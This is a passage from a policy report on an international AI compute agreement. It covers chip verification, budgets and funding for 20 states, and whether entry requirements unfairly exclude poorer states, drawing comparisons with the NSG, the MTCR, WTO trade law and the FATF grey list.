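running day and night. If they were H100s in one regional centre, they would fill nine racks, and two inspectors could check them all in an afternoon. They could also reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about 41 days, so inspectors would need to see records of the jobs as well as the chips. Spread evenly across 54 countries, the same chips would come to about five per country, too few for any of them to have to register a cluster, but much easier to lose. A shared pool is the better choice for verification, and it would also let a university use more than five chips at a time.

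Members could also pay for rented computing in data centres that inspectors already visit. At the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier, 2.5 million hours a year would cost about $6.3 million. Giving 1,000 H100s to each of 20 states would instead cost about $625 million at 2025 prices, before buildings and electricity. It would also give each state enough chips in one place to reach the ceiling in 12 days.

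When a state receives rented computing, someone else can switch it off. SAIIA argues that countries without their own infrastructure have only rented sovereignty. The agreement would need to guarantee supply for a fixed period, preferably from more than one country.

There is a good case for tying access to verification. It gives a state with few chips something it wants, as radiotherapy did for Benin. The supplier can also record serial numbers before delivery and write a right of inspection into the contract, which is much easier than finding the chips later. Governments already attach similar conditions. According to PolicyRisk, a 2025 presidential order requires companies that want to join an American programme for exporting AI systems to comply with export controls and end-user rules. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the Barbados summit that market access should depend on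 accepting a set of AI security principles.

One argument against supplying chips in exchange for inspections is that a government that joins for the chips may lose interest in inspections once it has them. Suppliers cannot take hardware back as easily as they can cancel a rental. Conditions also give power to whoever judges whether a state has met them. At the UN in September 2026, Pakistan supported slowing frontier AI but warned that this "must not become a new form of gatekeeping", according to *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). Finally, the condition works only if both the United States and China apply it, because otherwise buyers would go to the supplier that did not demand inspections.

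A staged offer would avoid the worst of these problems. Legal help and training should come with membership, without further conditions, because a weak state needs them to build its capacity. Rented computing could start once the state had named a contact and answered a mock complaint in time. Chips would follow only after its registry had passed a test, and each delivery would be registered immediately. If the state later failed a test, its next delivery would be delayed, but its hospitals and universities would keep the computing they already used unless there was evidence of diversion.

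A country can accept foreign funding for computing infrastructure and still apply its own rules. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) reports that the UAE's technology group G42 and its partners agreed in 2026 to build a supercomputer in India with Emirati money and American chips, under Indian rules that require data to stay in the country. At 8 exaflops (8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second), it would count as roughly 8,000 H100-equivalents if the figure refers to 16-bit precision. One deal of this size would end the exemption for a country that had joined the agreement on lighter terms.

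### A budget for 20 states

The estimate below covers 20 states for three years and leaves out any computing power offered as an incentive. The low case assumes that governments pay their own staff and that experts visit part-time. In the high case, two foreign engineers work full-time in each country.

| Item | Low case | Cost | High case | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal drafting | $150,000 per state | $3.0m | $400,000 per state | $8.0m |
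| Registry software | $2m to build; $50,000 per state a year | $5.0m | $6m to build; $150,000 per state a year | $15.0m |
| Customs training | One $50,000 course per state a year | $3.0m | Three $75,000 courses per state a year | $13.5m |
| Visiting inspectors | Two part-time per state, $47,000 a year each | $5.6m | Two full-time per state, $316,000 a year each | $37.9m |
| Evaluation fellowships | One per state, $60,000 | $1.2m | One per state each year, $100,000 | $6.0m |
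| Shared test tools | $1m a year | $3.0m | $3m a year | $9.0m |
| Local salaries | Paid by the government | None | Three officials per state, $80,000 a year each | $14.4m |
| Management and independent evaluation | 10 per cent | $2.1m | 15 per cent | $15.6m |
| **Total** | | **$22.9m** | | **$119.4m** |

Three of these prices come from real programmes. The $150,000 for legal work is the most that a UN fund for arms regulation pays for an operational project of up to a year, according to fundsforNGOs. The part-time rate comes from a two-year award of $2.25 million to CRDF Global, an American non-profit, for a team of 24 export control experts. The full-time rate comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), which requested $6 million for 19 specialised engineers. Local salaries are set at $80,000, as in the earlier evaluation budgets.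 The other prices are guesses, and software is the most likely to cost more than planned.

The low case costs about $380,000 per state a year and the high case $2 million. Visiting inspectors account for more than a third of the high-case cost before management, so sharing them between neighbours would save the most. If each pair of engineers served two countries, the total cost would fall by $19 million, or nearly $22 million with management costs included.

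In the high case, each government would also suddenly have to find $240,000 for salaries and up to $150,000 for software in the fourth year. Donors could instead pay all the salaries in the first year, two-thirds in the second and one-third in the third. This would cut their salary bill from $14.4 million to $9.6 million, and governments would have the posts in their own budgets before the aid ended.

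Donors could also hold back part of the money until a state passed its tests. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002, ties its payments to agreed targets. For an AI programme, this would suit later payments better than the first, because a state has to buy its registry before anyone can test it.

### Three ways to pay

Even the high case is about $40 million a year, far less than the $3 billion Guterres wants for his fund. So when choosing a funding source, who controls the money and whether it arrives matter more than how much the source can raise.

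Assessed contributions, the compulsory shares that members pay, are the most predictable source of funding. If every UN member joined and paid on the UN's scale, the United States would pay 22 per cent of the high-case cost, or $8.8 million a year, and China about 20 per cent, or $8 million. The poorest states would pay about $400 each. But members do not always pay on time. If they paid only 84 per cent of what they owed, the share paid for the nuclear test ban in 2025, the programme would be short by $6.4 million, roughly the cost of 20 full-time engineers.

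Voluntary donations can start before a treaty takes effect, and a donor with relevant experience can send people as well as money. But donors choose which countries to help and can withdraw at any time. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, relied on voluntary money for 95 per cent of its budget (UNIDIR 2025). A research institute can postpone a study when a donor drops out, but a registry soon becomes inaccurate without money for updates.

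A levy on chip sales would make the industry pay for some of the checking its products require. The UN report describes a voluntary version, in which large technology companies would donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. For every $100 billion of AI chips sold, the lower rate would raise $10 million, enough for the low case, and the higher rate would raise $50 million, enough for the high case. Nvidia alone sells more than $100 billion of data-centre products a year. At the higher rate, the charge on an H100 would be about $16.

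The airline ticket charge that helps fund Unitaid, a global health agency, is a precedent for a chip levy. It has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006. If the chip levy were compulsory, each payment would also create a record of who sold how many chips to whom, which the registry office needs.

But the few countries where chip companies are based would have to pass the levy, so they could also withhold it. The levy would not cover resales by smugglers. An inspectorate funded by the levy would also have a financial interest in more chip sales, even though the AI limits it enforced might reduce them.

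It would probably be best to fund the parts that must never stop, such as registry software and test tools, from assessed contributions. In the high case, these parts cost $8 million a year before management. Donors could pay for courses, fellowships and visiting inspectors, which can survive a late payment. A levy could pay for rented computing, where demand is likely to grow with chip sales. The proceeds should go to a separate fund that the inspectorate does not control.

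## When do technical requirements shut poorer states out unfairly?

Even with aid, some states would fail an entry test, and members would have to decide whether to refuse them. There are serious arguments for refusing them and for considering refusal unfair.

### A weak member as a way around the rules

One argument for strict requirements is that smugglers can route shipments through the weakest member. Suppose that 49 members each stop 80 per cent of illegal chip shipments and a fiftieth stops only 10 per cent. The average is 78.6 per cent, but smugglers who know which member is weak will ship everything through it and lose only 10 per cent. That member can make the other 49 members' controls ineffective even if it owns hardly any chips and its government is honest.

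Admitting a state that cannot control its exports could make the problem worse, because the MIRI draft presumes approval for chip sales between members. Smugglers could then divert chips that the state had bought legally.

The 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) coordinate their rules on nuclear exports. Before approving a sale of equipment that also has civilian uses, a member government considers whether the buyer's country has export controls good enough to prevent diversion, according to VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025).

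Requirements can also give governments a reason to change their behavior. Poland and the Czech Republic destroyed their ballistic missiles partly to improve their chances of joining the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* (2021). MTCR members would have had less influence over those missiles if they had admitted the two countries first.

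### A neutral rule that picks the winners

The opposing argument is that rich states can control who joins by writing requirements only they can meet, while appearing to apply a neutral standard. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), for example, recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it tested a device before 1 January 1967. The rule applies to every country, but only five had tested by then. Nuclear officials in India and Pakistan have described the treaty as discrimination by rich states with advanced technology, as Hibbs reports in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (2024).

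An AI agreement could have the same effect if it required every applicant to have a proven record of testing frontier models, since only a handful of governments have one. SAIIA argues that whoever owns the infrastructure sets the terms for everyone else. South Africa used its 2025 G20 presidency to demand a role for developing countries in writing AI rules, not just implementing them.

Exclusion could also perpetuate itself. A rejected state would have trouble buying chips, so its engineers would get little experience with large clusters, and it would be no better prepared when it applied again. Africa's data centres already mostly run models and rarely train them.

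Supporters of strict requirements reply that a rule is not unfair just because rich countries find it easier to follow. Poor countries would suffer too if chips smuggled through a weak member ended up in a dangerous project. This is a good defence of a requirement only if the requirement helps prevent smuggling. Members need a way to tell which requirements do, and trade law offers one.

### What trade law calls a disguised restriction

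Governments often defend import barriers as protection for health or the environment, and sometimes they are right. Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty, therefore allows exceptions to ordinary trade rules for a list of purposes. Its opening clause, reprinted in the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT*, bars governments from using an exception for "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail", or as "a disguised restriction on international trade".

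According to a guide by Japan's trade ministry, METI, WTO adjudicators first ask whether the rule fits one of the listed purposes, and then whether the government applies it in a way that the opening clause allows. The government that made the rule has to prove both. A government that fails only on the opening clause can keep the rule but must change how it applies it. The trade lawyer Bartels says a number of disputes were decided on the opening clause.

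A trade dispute over shrimp is one example. From May 1996 the United States banned shrimp from any country that did not make its trawlers use devices that let sea turtles escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate purpose but ruled that the ban discriminated unfairly, because the United States had given countries in and around the Caribbean three years to adapt and the four complainants about four months, and had insisted on essentially the American method. The United States then agreed to accept other methods that protected turtles equally well, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised rule.

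Under a separate WTO agreement on technical regulations for products, governments must treat imports no less favourably than similar domestic goods, and their regulations may not restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate objective (WTO, *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*).

Together, these rules suggest four questions about any requirement for joining an AI agreement:

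1. Does it serve a duty stated in the agreement?
2. Is it no stricter than that duty needs?
3. Does it apply equally to members and applicants?
4. Is there a cheaper way to the same end?

A technical requirement can be too strict or too expensive, and these are separate problems. A registry rule is too strict if it covers every chip when the duty concerns only clusters. It is too expensive if it makes each state write its own software when the inspectorate could supply one program to all. Lighter terms for states with few chips can still count as equal treatment, because the GATT compares countries "where the same conditions prevail", and a state with 50 chips is not in the same position as one with two million.

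The comparison is limited because WTO law governs trade and would not bind the members of an AI agreement when they decided whom to admit. Public Citizen, an American campaign group, also argues that the WTO's tests have become so strict that few governments succeed with a defence. It counted only two successes, both about conserving natural resources. If members of an AI agreement copied those tests, they might be unable to defend a sensible requirement.

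The GATT's separate exception for national security creates the opposite danger, because governments could call almost any decision about AI a matter of security. Negotiators would do better to answer the four questions in writing when they draft each requirement than to wait for a rejected state to bring a case.

### India and the export-control clubs

Three groups of exporting states have judged applicants for decades: the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. All three admit new members by consensus, so any member can block an applicant.

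The published criteria of the MTCR, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the NSG overlap a good deal. The criteria described here come from the MTCR's *Membership* page, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) and, for the NSG, IDSA's *Membership Expansion in the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2016).

| Club | What members consider | India's result |
|---|---|---|
| MTCR | Lasting commitment to non-proliferation; export controls that are based in law and enforced | Blocked in October 2015, admitted in June 2016 |
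| Wassenaar Arrangement | Production or export of arms or industrial equipment; support for non-proliferation treaties, including the NPT; fully effective export controls | Admitted between 2016 and 2018, chaired the main meeting in 2023 |
| NSG | Ability to supply nuclear goods; export controls based in law; membership of the NPT | Applied in 2016, still waiting in January 2026 |

Most of these criteria serve the clubs' purposes. A state that joins a group of exporters should be able to control its exports. The Wassenaar Arrangement's focus on producers and exporters suits a club of suppliers, but it would be a poor model for an AI agreement, which also needs members that only import chips or let them pass through.

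Meeting the criteria does not guarantee admission. Italy blocked India's MTCR application in 2015, and no other member supported the veto, according to Defense News' *Italy Blocks Indian Application to MTCR* (2015). Italy gave no explanation (Lowy Institute, *What India has learnt about export control politics*). An official who attended the meeting thought the likely reason was India's arrest of two Italian marines over the death of a fisherman (Davenport, 2015, *India's Bid to Join Missile Regime Fails*). Eight months later, relations had improved and Italy let the deadline for objections pass, Deccan Herald reported. If these accounts are right, Italy blocked India over a criminal case unrelated to missiles.

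Nine other countries applied to the MTCR in 2015, and none got in. Davenport's source said Russia had objected to several eastern European applicants, including Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. By contrast, the members had a relevant reason to reject China's application in 2004, because they were concerned that Chinese organisations were still supplying sensitive technology to countries such as North Korea.

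The clubs also do not apply their rules consistently. American policy is that new MTCR members without recognised nuclear-weapon status should give up missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. But the United States let Ukraine keep its Scud missiles in 1998 and later allowed South Korea to develop missiles with a range of up to 300 km. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* calls for faster reporting of refused exports and cites a US government audit that found 65 per cent of members were not fulfilling their obligations. An applicant could reasonably object to being held to a standard that most members do not meet.

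India's application to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is harder to judge. Both the NSG and the Wassenaar Arrangement consider whether an applicant has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India never has, yet only Wassenaar admitted it. Some of this difference is fair, because the treaty's ban on helping others acquire nuclear weapons matters more to a group that controls nuclear exports than to one concerned with conventional arms.

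However, the NSG has not treated NPT membership as a fixed requirement. Its 2001 guidance lists membership as one factor "among others", and France was a founding member of the group but did not join the treaty until 1992. The United States has argued that NPT membership is only one consideration, while opponents of India's bid to join the group give it much more weight, according to Biswas. CAPSS (2026) names Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, Switzerland and China as the main opponents. China wants criteria that would also allow its ally Pakistan to join, while India wants the group to consider its case alone.

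India already has many of the benefits of NSG membership. In 2008, under American pressure, the NSG exempted it from its rule against selling nuclear goods to countries without full IAEA safeguards. Goldschmidt (2011), in *NSG Membership*, argued that this damaged the credibility of the non-proliferation system, and proposed criteria for admitting states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An exemption for one important country is hard to defend as a neutral technical decision.

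India's experience is evidence that a veto combined with vague criteria lets members refuse an applicant for any reason. It is not evidence that technical tests exclude poor states, because India has nuclear weapons and a space programme. Jordan and Namibia, two smaller states that belong to the NPT, have also applied to the NSG. Hibbs reported in 2024 that the group had made no membership decisions since 2018, so their applications were waiting too.

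The Nuclear Suppliers Group denies that its rules are discriminatory, arguing that members importing nuclear goods must give the same assurances as everyone else. This is a fair answer about trade, but it does not address who writes the rules. A state outside the group can promise to follow its guidelines by writing to the head of the IAEA. The MTCR has a similar option, which Estonia and Latvia have used.

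That kind of half-membership would be less useful under an AI agreement. The MTCR's guidelines treat exports to members and non-members alike, so a state can stay outside without losing its right to buy. Under the MIRI draft, an outsider would lose its presumed access to chips even if it followed every rule. An unfair refusal would therefore harm a state much more, and the members should have to give reasons for refusing.

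### The grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, has had to deal with weak states more directly. It publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious gaps in their controls. Each listed country agrees to a plan to close the gaps, and experts from its region and elsewhere follow its progress.

Listing can be expensive, because banks and investors become more cautious. Kida and Paetzold estimated in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund that listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. For a country with a GDP of $10 billion, that would be $760 million. The country's own loss would be smaller, since capital inflows include loans it would have to repay. But the drop in inflows is about 380 times the $2 million a year that the most expensive aid package for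 an AI agreement would cost per state. The estimate is an average for emerging and developing economies, so it can't show whether the weakest states lose more or less than the others.

In October 2024 the FATF (2024) changed its criteria to reduce the pressure on the least developed countries. A country that meets the conditions for referral now gets priority for review if it is an FATF member, has a high income, or has a financial sector with assets above $10 billion. High-income countries with no more than two banks are exempt from the income rule. The FATF gives priority to a least developed country only if it agrees that the country poses a significant risk, and the country may then have two years to make progress before a decision on listing.

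The FATF expects these changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the next round of assessments. Fewer listings would not mean the countries' controls had improved. Tom Keatinge of the think tank RUSI also wanted stricter standards for the international financial centres that handle illicit money, according to *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024).

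The new criteria do better on the four questions than the export-control clubs. The FATF examines its own members as a priority, and it considers both how weak a country is and how much harm that weakness could do. An AI inspectorate could also consider how many chips a state holds and how many pass through its ports. A poor country with no chip trade would get time and help, while an equally poor transit hub would face full checks. This would address much of the worry about weak members without excluding every state with a small administration.

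### Three possible AI requirements

The table applies the four questions to a state with few chips, assuming the agreement requires members to declare clusters, control chip transfers and limit training.

| Question | National evaluation institute | Chip registry | One supplier's tracking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it serve a stated duty? | No, because the state has no frontier models to test | Yes, it is the basis for declarations and inspections | Partly, since it can help to detect diversion |
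| Is it no stricter than needed? | No, access to an expert is enough | Yes, if it covers only clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and the state renews it yearly | No, because other methods can confirm where chips are |
| Does it apply equally? | No, if existing members without an institute can stay | Yes, if members file registers and take the same tests | No, if the supplier's home country is exempt |
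| Is there a cheaper way? | Yes, shared evaluators and open test records | No, but shared software lowers the cost | Yes, a short inspection |
| **Result** | **Fails** | **Passes, on these conditions** | **Fails** |

Requiring an evaluation institute makes sense only for states that develop frontier models. The best argument for requiring every member to have one is that every member may have to vote on sanctions after a disputed test. But a government can question a result without being able to run the test itself, and even the Australian and American institutes could not afford the full testing on their present budgets.

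Requiring a registry is fair because neither sellers' records nor inspections can replace it. Two or three officials at $80,000 each, plus $50,000 for software, would cost $210,000 to $290,000 a year. That is still a burden for a very poor country, so donors might have to pay at first.

The registry requirement could become a disguised barrier if members applied it differently to newcomers. For example, the founding members might give themselves 120 days after joining to file their first register, but require later applicants to finish theirs before being admitted. The founders would then have more time for the same task, as the countries around the Caribbean did in the shrimp dispute. A later applicant should be able to join with a registry law and a named office, and then get at least the same 120 days to file.

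A state could not comply with a rule requiring a tracking tool if the tool did not cover its chips, even if the tool were free, as Nvidia's is. Nvidia also plans to require its tool only outside the United States. If a state had only three 16-chip clusters at sites close together, two inspectors could instead count all 48 chips in an afternoon.

A small change would make the requirement fair. The agreement could ask members to show that declared chips are still where they should be, set the accuracy required, and accept any method that achieves it. A state could then use Nvidia's tool, a timing server run by the inspectorate, or visits. The WTO agreement on technical regulations likewise requires governments to specify performance instead of design wherever appropriate.

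Negotiators should also add up the staff and money needed to meet all the requirements. Five rules that each need one new official may each seem manageable, but a ministry with three staff could not follow all five. If the total is too high, donors can pay for more of the work or the state can have more time to comply.

None of this would help an applicant that passed every test but was then vetoed. If the American and Chinese vetoes in the MIRI draft covered admission, either country could keep out a state over an unrelated quarrel, as Italy apparently did. A fairer rule would admit any applicant that passed unless a member named a duty the applicant could not perform and produced evidence within, say, 60 days. Independent assessors would then judge the objection. The United States and China would probably accept this rule more easily if they kept their separate vetoes over sales of chipmaking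 machines, where a mistake would be much harder to reverse.
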